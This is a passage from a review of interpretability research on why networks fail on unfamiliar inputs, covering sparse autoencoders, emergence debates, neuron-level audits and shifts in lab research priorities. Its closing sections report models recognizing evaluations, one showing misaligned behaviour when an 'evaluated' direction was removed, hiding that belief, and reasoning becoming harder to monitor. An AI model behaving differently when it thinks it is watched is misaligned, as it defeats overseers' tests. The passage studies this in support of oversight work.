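The example assumes that the researcher knows the directions. For a real network, the researcher has to learn them from data, and this proved harder when Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. When sparse coding was given the true directions, it led to correct answers on about 97% of new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it beat a linear probe with up to 500 concepts, by 92% to 83%, but did worse than the probe with many more. SAE features offered no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations.

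More training data helped sparse coding but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts, about a thousand examples were enough to raise sparse coding's correlation between the recovered and true strengths from about 0.5 to 0.98. Replacing the SAEs' encoders with sparse coding while keeping their dictionaries barely improved the results, because many of the dictionaries' directions were badly wrong. The three-concept example therefore explains only part of why trained SAEs fail. With 5,000 concepts, sparse coding's own dictionaries were no better, and their directions had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones. A language model may well represent far more than 5,000 concepts.

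The differences were small on real language models. In Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using sparse coding averaged 95.8% across eight sets of texts, compared with 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for an SAE. All eight sets resembled the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so they could not test whether new combinations cause the same failure in a real model.

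### SAE probes on shifted text

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for 113 classification tasks and, for eight of them, prepared test data that differed from the training data. They translated the texts in three tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three more, and used existing harder versions of a grammar task and a logic task. Probes on SAE features often generalized worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

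One possible reason is that the probes used irrelevant features. To test this, the researchers had one language model describe the eight most useful features for a task and another rank them by relevance. In a task to detect the phrase "living room" in a text, the top-ranked feature responds to mentions of living rooms, and the lowest-ranked one responds to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe's score on shifted data by 0.024 in this task and by 0.052 in the logic task, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These gains are modest, so irrelevant features probably explain only part of the problem. Some relevant features may also stop responding when the text changes, for example when it is translated into another language.

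This result is less favourable than SHIFT's success with the profession classifier. But SHIFT relied on a person to discard features that looked useful in the training data, and no one does this when a probe is trained automatically.

A good feature may also exist in the dictionary without the researcher finding it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They searched dictionaries of about 131,000 features using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about text passages, including some that the passages don't answer. The best single features classified about 80% of other SQuAD questions correctly, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the raw activations.

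They then tried these features on other kinds of unanswerable question, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the age of an obscure person. At layer 31, some features did as well as the linear probe on questions similar to SQuAD's, but the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on the questions about people. At layer 20, almost all the top features failed on the questions about people too. The layer-20 dictionary contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the questions about people, but they were not the ones the SQuAD search had selected. Combining more of the SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other questions.

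Someone investigating why Gemma invents facts about obscure people could therefore check the SQuAD features, see nothing unusual and conclude that the model has no internal sign that it lacks the answer. A search on the failing questions themselves might find such a sign, or it might find something narrower than answerability, such as a feature for celebrities, as Heindrich and colleagues suggest. The model may have no single feature for answerability.

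### Better results with images

SAEs have done better in some image models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs and tested them on four other collections with the same categories. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first with the network's raw output vectors and then with SAE features. DINOv2 and CLIP produce general-purpose descriptions of images, while the ResNet was trained only on ImageNet.

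| Test images | DINOv2, raw | DINOv2, SAE | CLIP, raw | CLIP, SAE | ResNet, raw | ResNet, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

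The SAE helped DINOv2 on three collections but lowered its score by almost nine points on the artistic images, which arguably differ from photographs as much as the sketches do. It made the ResNet worse everywhere. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet's narrow training, which would mean that an SAE can only find general features in a network that has them. They also suspect that training the SAEs on ImageNet made the ImageNet classifiers easier to fit, and say that more tuning might have improved the results with raw vectors. The table is evidence that SAE features don't always generalize badly, but it doesn't show how to predict which kinds of shift they will generalize to.

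### Adapting the dictionary to new inputs

If the dictionary is the problem, one could adjust it to the unusual inputs before tracing a failure. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, start from the observation that activations are large along only a few directions. A dictionary that learned from familiar inputs points mainly along the directions those inputs use. On inputs of another kind, the network may use different ones. The researchers measure the mismatch as

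gap = ‖P_new − P_dictionary‖

where each P is the projection onto a set of main directions, those of the new activations or those of the dictionary. They prove that the avoidable part of the error from projecting the new activations onto the dictionary's main directions lies between two constant multiples of gap².

The method rotates the dictionary onto the new main directions, changing it as little as possible, and then refits each direction so that the dictionary reconstructs the new activations. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors and took 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, compared with about four hours for retraining.

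To test the result, Lim and colleagues removed the 32 features that seemed to matter most for a prediction and measured how far the model's score for that prediction dropped. A larger drop means that the features account for more of what the model did. For transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, the drop grew from 0.737 to 0.963 for GPT-2 small on prompts designed to induce hallucinations, and from 0.828 to 1.652 for Pythia-1.4B on financial filings. For an SAE on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it grew only from 0.7892 to 0.7936.

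Mismatched directions can't be the whole explanation. In GPT-2, the rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered the measure from 0.74 to 0.44, while refitting alone raised the measure to 0.85 but left most of the gap. The method also leaves the encoder unchanged, so an encoder that assigns a concept a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.9 will still do so. The features keep their labels while their directions change, so a label that was right on familiar inputs may no longer describe what the feature does.

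### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

An SAE is one of many ways to replace a network's activations with something simpler. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that such replacements can look accurate and then fail on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket. The second layer's attention head finds the most recent bracket that is still open. They simplified the vectors that determine this head's attention by keeping only the few dimensions along which the vectors varied most on training strings.

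With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, its predictions often differed from the original's, even though the original handled them almost perfectly. The removed dimensions mattered mainly on the new structures, so a researcher who relied on the simplified model would have predicted failures that the original doesn't have.

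Another simplification had the opposite fault. It made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, whereas the original also gives some attention to others. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Some of the original's errors may therefore have come from its attention to other brackets, which the simplification had removed as unwanted detail.

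Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, and smaller where many nearby cues point to the same answer. This is a problem for studying failures, because errors in brackets, arithmetic and two-step recall mostly involve predictions that need this precision.

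The same concern applies to the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used to trace Claude's answers about Dallas and Michael Jordan. They built the graphs from a replacement model, in which interpretable features stand in for the feed-forward neurons. It copies the original model's attention patterns for each prompt without explaining them. Uninterpretable "error nodes" make up any difference between its output and the original's. On an unusual prompt, more of the computation may pass through the error nodes, which would at least show the researcher that the features are missing something.

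The researchers' rough estimate is that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this difficult to quantify. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate doesn't show what share of failures have a local cause. When Claude wrote rhyming poems, for example, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of them. In the other poems, either Claude had not planned the word or the dictionary had no feature for it, and the researchers could not tell which from the graphs. They say that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

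### Whether features are the network's own units

Better dictionaries might solve all these problems. A deeper objection is that even an excellent summary of the activations may not use the units the network computes with. Chughtai and Bushnaq, in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, imagine a network that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. The natural features are "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", two of which are active for any object. SAE training rewards having few active features, so it will favour "blue square", "red square" and so on, with only one active at a time. Adjusting the reward probably won't help, because the dictionary of whole objects is the shorter description of the activations.

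This may do little harm on familiar objects. One reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq is that "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so a researcher can add up their effects to get the effect of "red". The SAE would then describe the same concepts at a different level of detail. But the reply is weaker for new combinations. Suppose the SAE's training data contained no blue circles. The network might still represent one correctly by combining its codes for colour and shape, as the role-and-filler experiments suggest networks can. The SAE's dictionary would have no entry for it and might describe it as a mixture of "blue square" and "red circle". A researcher could easily conclude that the network itself had misrepresented the blue circle.

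Activations can also contain structure that the network never uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq give the example of a layer that approximates x² with ten neurons. Later layers use only one combination of the ten, but an SAE trained only on the neurons' activations has no information about which one, and it will probably find several other directions. These may look meaningful because they respond to related inputs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a similar suspicion about features that look meaningful. It reports that automatic scores of how well people could interpret SAE features do not indicate whether the underlying network had learned anything.

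Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using information about what later layers do with the activations, as transcoders do to some extent, or decomposing the weights directly. The weights are the same for every input, so a decomposition of them would depend less on which inputs the researcher had collected.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove a limit that better training can't remove. Each unit of a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several units are all active therefore contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. If examples that don't belong to a concept lie between examples that do, no finite set of units can be active together on only and all the examples that belong. They also note that a set of units can match a concept perfectly on the available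 data and still be active across large empty regions around it. New inputs may fall in those regions.

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether everything a network knows has to appear as a feature. Smith accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many features as directions, but doubts the strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep found a better expected result for it. The program stores its choice but may not store the reason for it. Smith uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "tacit" for knowledge that exists only in how the whole system behaves. A network could similarly use a collection of circuits and rules of thumb to move a knight correctly, without having a feature for the rule.

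A reader objected that no current method could tell whether the strong hypothesis was false or was true but involved features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit the hypothesis would be evidence against it, and cited evidence of features that need more than one dimension. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong". If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith still thinks SAEs are useful approximations for exploring and debugging a model.

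These doubts matter more when a search for the responsible features finds nothing than when it succeeds. The weak hypothesis is enough for a successful trace. For example, the gender features in Pythia caused its classifier's errors whether or not everything else in the network is a feature. If the search finds nothing, concluding that the failure has no local cause requires the strong hypothesis, a nearly complete dictionary, and some assurance that both still hold on the inputs where the network failed.

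## Emergence and the limits of explaining a network by its parts

Some researchers expect searches for a local cause to fail, however good the dictionary of features is. They regard a large network as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour emerges from so many interactions that studying its parts separately explains little. If they are right, some generalization failures can't be traced to particular features.

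People use "emergence" for at least three claims about neural networks. The mildest is that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. The second is that a whole can behave unlike any of its parts. The third, which is much stronger, is that nobody can explain the whole from its parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, move quickly from one to the next. They describe emergent properties as those that appear at a certain level of complexity and that systems with fewer of the same components lack. They rephrase this as the whole being more than the sum of its parts, and they doubt that a step-by-step analysis of such a system can succeed.

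### Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The model fails at the task 40% of the time, although it fails at each of the ten steps only 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is therefore much higher than the rate for any single step, yet the step failures explain it completely. Most failed runs can also be traced to one step, because the probability of exactly one wrong step is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.32, which accounts for nearly four out of five failures.

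The same arithmetic can make an ability seem to appear suddenly:

| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all ten | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If larger models improve steadily on each step of a task with many steps, their accuracy on the whole task stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability arose this way, because the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. Some jumps do reflect a change inside the network, as when transformers suddenly learned to combine facts long after memorizing their training data. But researchers traced that change to particular layers, so even a real jump can sometimes be explained by a network's parts.

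The 60% figure assumes that the steps fail independently. If errors always occurred together, the model would complete the task 95% of the time, and if they never did, 50% of the time. As long as each step remains 95% reliable, the success rate must stay within this range. A success rate of 30% would therefore mean that the steps had become less reliable when combined.

This seems to have happened with the soft prompts. If combining two skills left each as reliable as before, skills that are each right 90% of the time should succeed together at least 80% of the time. But when the models were given both skills in a single call, they almost always failed on the digit problems. Such cases are a more serious challenge to explanation by parts, because measuring each part alone gives the wrong answer about what it does when combined with others.

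### When a whole is only a sum

The philosopher William Wimsatt tried to say exactly what it would take for a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity* (1997), counts a property of a system as a mere sum only if it meets four conditions:

1. Swapping parts with each other, or with equivalent parts from elsewhere, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its kind.
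3. Taking the system apart and regrouping the parts leaves it unchanged.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another.

The mass of a heap of stones meets all four conditions for practical purposes, but few other properties do. A transformer's accuracy fails the first because swapping an early layer with a late one would usually ruin it. It fails the fourth because the effects of backup heads and counterweights depend on what other components do.

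Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organized, and he considers this compatible with explaining it by the parts. A watch keeps time only when its gears are in the right places, so timekeeping is emergent in his sense, but a watchmaker can still explain it by describing each gear and how the gears are arranged.

In a later paper, Wimsatt warned that people easily mistake a whole for the sum of its parts. An approximation may hide the interactions, or a result that holds under some conditions may be wrongly extended to others. Splitting a transformer's score into direct contributions carries this risk, because terms that add up on one run may not add up after someone changes a component. Wimsatt also suggested that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions. Trained networks may too, since features gave the clearest account of the profession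 classifier and layers the clearest account of two-step recall.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon asked when one can study a system's parts separately without going far wrong. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than interactions between them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through their overall state. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms. The temperature evens out quickly within each room and slowly between rooms, so one can predict a room's average temperature without tracking every spot in the rooms next door.

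Simon thought that a complex whole is more than the sum of its parts in the practical sense that inferring its properties from those of its parts is "not a trivial matter". He denied that it is more than their sum in any metaphysical sense. On this view, how far a network can be explained by its parts is an empirical question about how strongly those parts interact.

The measurements from GPT-2 small are mixed. Interactions between two heads of the name circuit were usually small, but one head's interaction with the rest of the model cancelled most of that head's own contribution. Weak interactions can also add up. If each of the 143 other heads changed a head's effect by the typical 2.62% in the same direction, the total change would be nearly four times the effect itself. Testing a few pairs therefore cannot show that a network is nearly decomposable. *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes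 that non-linear causes are a further problem for Simon's idea. Where a small change can have a large effect, even a weak connection between subsystems may matter.

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson distinguished two assumptions behind such explanations. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a part. If the task is to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, decomposition gives "find the state" and "find its capital", and localization identifies the features that do each. Bechtel and Richardson treat both as working assumptions, which scientists revise when they fail. One can fail without the other. In Phi-4, writing a sign is a clear operation, but about fifteen layers share it, so a researcher could decompose the calculation correctly and still be unable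 to trace an error to a single layer.

### Parts whose job depends on context

Many philosophers of biology think that complex systems can't be explained by their parts, because what a part does depends on the rest of the system. Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, discusses a version of this view that Silberstein and colleagues call contextual emergence. In their example, a fluid is heated in a container. The container and the difference in temperature make the fluid form regular circulating units, which then constrain how individual particles move. They think brains are organized in a similar way, so decomposition and localization fail for brains.

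Burnston agrees that brains are thoroughly context-sensitive but rejects the conclusion. In his view, context-sensitivity refutes only "atomism", the strategy of finding out what each part does by itself and then explaining the whole as interactions between parts with those fixed functions. If some parts detect the context and others change their behaviour in response, that change has a mechanism, which an explanation by parts can include. He argues that neuroscientists often find such mechanisms.

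The heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrate his point. A description of their function based only on ordinary prose would have been wrong for records of code changes, where some of them attend to "@@". But the researchers found this trigger and used it to predict a failure, so in this case the heads' sensitivity to context helped explain that failure.

Silberstein has replied that mechanists who accept this much have weakened decomposition and localization so far that they are only redescribing emergence in their own terms. Burnston takes this worry seriously and wants to settle the dispute by looking at how scientists work. In practice, a mechanist who finds that a part behaves differently in a new context should look for whatever detects the context, while a defender of contextual emergence would describe the organization of the whole. For networks, the size test also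 keeps the mechanist's claim from becoming empty, because it rules out explanations that need the state of the entire network to specify the context.

However, Burnston's argument depends on whether the mechanisms can be found. Nobody has yet found what makes two soft prompts incompatible, so his argument justifies searching further but doesn't show whether the search will succeed.

### Behaviour that one can only simulate

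The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes weak from strong emergence. Burnston describes strong emergence as a discontinuity in nature, with new higher-level laws that the basic physical laws don't determine. This would rule out explaining the whole from its parts, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a neural network, because a computer calculates every activation from only the input and the weights.

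The philosopher Mark Bedau's definition of weak emergence fits better. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts, their surroundings and the rules they follow, but only by simulating the system. Bedau's standard example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules determine everything that happens, but there may be no quicker way to learn whether a pattern will grow forever than to run it.

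Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its result in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Critics of interpretability can argue that if large networks are irreducible, no summary that a person could read will predict what they do on every input. That may well be true, but tracing a failure requires much less. The failure has already happened, so the researcher can record the run, change one thing and run it again. Similarly, irreducibility does not prevent someone from finding out what destroyed a stable block in the Game of Life. They can see a small moving pattern collide with the block, then delete the pattern and confirm that the block survives.

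Computational irreducibility is a bigger obstacle to the prediction test, which requires a researcher to say in advance which untried inputs will cause a failure. But a process that is irreducible in general can have parts that behave simply. For example, the average that the bracket-counting transformer computes was enough to predict its errors without running the model. A single pass through a transformer also takes a fixed and fairly small number of steps. An agent that acts thousands of times in a changing environment is closer to the systems Wolfram has in mind, because each action alters the inputs to the next.

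### The case against taking networks apart

Hendrycks and Hiscott's most specific argument concerns compression. The weights of a leading model occupy terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might occupy a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a text that short could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, the model itself could be far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. A summary must leave something out, and they expect it to leave out the edge cases, where risks often arise.

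The compression argument applies directly to generalization failures, which are mostly edge cases, and some evidence supports it. The published circuits for GPT-2's name task reproduced nearly all of the model's right answers but fewer than half of its errors. However, the argument is about explaining a whole model. To explain one failure, a researcher only has to describe what differed from a successful run. A paragraph is enough to explain why the bracket counter fails on long lists, although that model is very small and the researchers trained it to be easy to interpret.

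The critics also point to the field's record. Maps meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on barely changed when researchers randomized some of its layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. Researchers spent months identifying components for one task in a 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model, but these components explained less when the task's format changed slightly. In the last two cases, the explanation failed to generalize, as sometimes happens with SAE features.

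Hendrycks and Hiscott's May 2025 conclusion that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even then, because SHIFT had already repaired a classifier that confused profession with gender. Later that year, researchers found the persona features behind emergent misalignment and made successful predictions about brackets.

They recommend an alternative, representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to strengthen or suppress a characteristic such as honesty. They note that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, and infer that organization matters more than individual components. Redundancy would explain this equally well. A pattern of activity across many neurons is also a feature in the usual sense. If changing such a pattern removes a failure and little else, that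 is good evidence for a local cause, even if the researcher began with the behaviour and worked down. Much of this dispute is therefore about where to start and whether neurons and circuits are the right units to study.

### Readable neurons and distributed facts

Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature in neurons for dogs, the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they misread the circuit, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. He also reports that changing the architecture, with the same model size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the network's last layer from almost zero to 99 to 100%.

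In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The exact shares depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included, and Cammarata presents the overall view as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also finds that neurons have concise descriptions and predictable activity.

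*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

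They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable. This weakens the argument that distributed processing can't be explained, although a failure with many readable causes would still not have a local cause. The finding also doesn't show that neurons remain as readable on the unfamiliar inputs that make a model fail.

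### Safety by listing every feature

Critics have a stronger case against using interpretability to guarantee that a model will not misbehave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trial, and that looking inside models might make it possible to block all of them systematically. A related proposal, enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous.

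A feature missing from the dictionary would defeat the guarantee, and current dictionaries are far from complete. Even a complete dictionary might not help. Every feature in the CoinRun agent, for example, could have looked harmless. If Smith is right that some knowledge is tacit, a harmful tendency might not correspond to any feature. Some features would also look dangerous in any capable model. A model that can write a convincing villain probably has a feature for villains, so finding that feature is weak evidence that the model will behave like one.

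Combinations make the problem much worse. A dictionary of 30 million features, the number used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, contains about 450 trillion pairs. Checking a million pairs per second would take about 14 years, and checking all the triples at that rate would take more than 100 million years. A researcher could ignore most of these combinations, because many features never occur together or cannot influence each other. But deciding which to ignore requires knowing how the network behaves on all the inputs it might receive, including unfamiliar ones.

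These objections apply less strongly to tracing a failure, because a trace needs to cover only the features and combinations that acted on a particular run, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. Even if listing them all is impossible, researchers could still find the cause of each failure after it happened.

### What a mechanistic explanation promises

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defended mechanistic interpretability in more philosophical terms in 2025. They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. On this view, researchers can also assess whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it fits what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe how causes lead step by step from input to output, and can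 be falsified.

The definition also excludes statistical laws that relate a model's size to its accuracy, which may be true and useful but do not describe steps inside the model. It excludes accounts of why a company chose its training data, because they are not about the model itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the field can succeed only if people can understand the explanations that networks contain. They call this assumption explanatory optimism and present it as a conjecture.

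Their account fits some generalization failures well. A network can contain a bad explanation of its data, such as "the coin is always on the right", and researchers can extract it as readily as a good one. The account offers less reason for optimism when an unfamiliar input triggers a jumble of processes that never worked together in training. Every step would still have a cause, but there might be no implicit explanation to extract, and the only accurate description might be a long list of small effects.

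### Diagnosis from the shape of a representation

Researchers can measure a representation as a whole instead of looking for its parts. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) sought measurements on familiar data that would predict how well a network does on unfamiliar data. They compare this approach to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone understood the biology.

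An image classifier turns each picture into a vector at its second-to-last layer, so all the pictures of one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues use a theory that relates the shape of these clouds to how easily a flat boundary can separate them:

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

Here P is the number of classes and R is the clouds' effective radius. D is their effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which they spread, with more weight on the points that matter for separating the classes. Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1. When the vectors are projected at random into a smaller space, N is the number of dimensions that space needs for the classes to remain separable at least half the time. A smaller N means better-separated classes.

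Accuracy on familiar images can fail to reveal a difference between networks, as an example with invented numbers shows. With ten classes and a radius of 1, a network with dimension D = 20 and utility Ψ = 0.8 has N = 200/1.6 = 125. Another with D = 10 and Ψ = 0.4 has N = 100/0.8 = 125. Both separate the familiar classes equally well, but the second has half the dimension and half the utility.

Chou and colleagues found that lower dimension and lower utility went with worse performance on new classes. They trained networks of five architectures on image collections such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and tested them on collections with other classes, such as CIFAR-100. They also varied the networks' depth, the training algorithm and its settings. Some networks were almost equally accurate on the familiar classes but differed markedly on the new ones. Dimension and utility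 tracked these differences far better than accuracy on the familiar classes did, and better than simpler statistics such as how many activations were zero.

They then examined 20 published architectures trained on ImageNet, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. Where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they also did better on new classes. In those cases, choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy, as people usually do, would have led to worse performance on new classes.

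The results so far concern prediction. To explain them, Chou and colleagues suggest that the weaker networks' features are overspecialized. A network that discards every difference irrelevant to its training classes has less information for telling apart new classes that depend on those differences. Testing this explanation would require changing the dimension alone, but changing a training setting such as the learning rate affects much more than the shape of the clouds. Chou and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues that comes closer to such a test. In that study, encouraging a network's features to be diverse and uncorrelated improved its performance on unfamiliar images and videos. But other studies cited by Chou and colleagues associate low dimension with better accuracy on familiar images, so a higher dimension is not always better.

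To test a network on new classes, researchers train a new linear classifier on its vectors. The result shows how useful the representation is for those classes in general, but unlike a trace, it doesn't explain why a particular picture received the wrong label. If later experiments show that low dimension causes poor performance, they will explain a generalization failure that has no local cause, because the shape of the clouds is a property of a whole layer. That explanation will also be compatible with one in terms of features, because the features determine the shape.

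### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had abandoned complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by progress in their own work and others'. They listed as obstacles superposition, especially across layers, and errors in SAE reconstruction that showed "no signs of going away". Self-repair also made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had begun to produce long chains of reasoning and use tools over many turns, which made the process researchers had to explain far more complicated.

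None of these reasons implies that networks are impossible to explain in principle, and the team says it can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time. It regards this approach as one bet among several and thinks people should judge it by its practical results.

The team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests that had revealed it in earlier models. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

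DeepMind's researchers now want each project to have a "proxy task", a measurable test of progress towards a larger goal. They say that without one, they spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations without learning whether this made the SAEs more useful. They had expected probes on SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but found that they mostly did not. One of their suggested tasks is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is similar to the prediction test for a local cause.

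Anthropic's update a year later puts more weight on urgency. Lindsey gives two reasons. Incidents are becoming more numerous, and investigating them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving manageable.

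The natural language autoencoder used in the investigation of Claude's cybersecurity incidents is a tool of this second kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two copies of a language model, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) also works above the level of circuits. It identifies a small set of internal concepts that a model can report and reason with, separate from a much larger amount of automatic processing.

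Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks favours methods that beat simple alternatives over methods that produce understanding. It adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a natural language autoencoder's description, which limits how much the description can help locate the cause of a failure.
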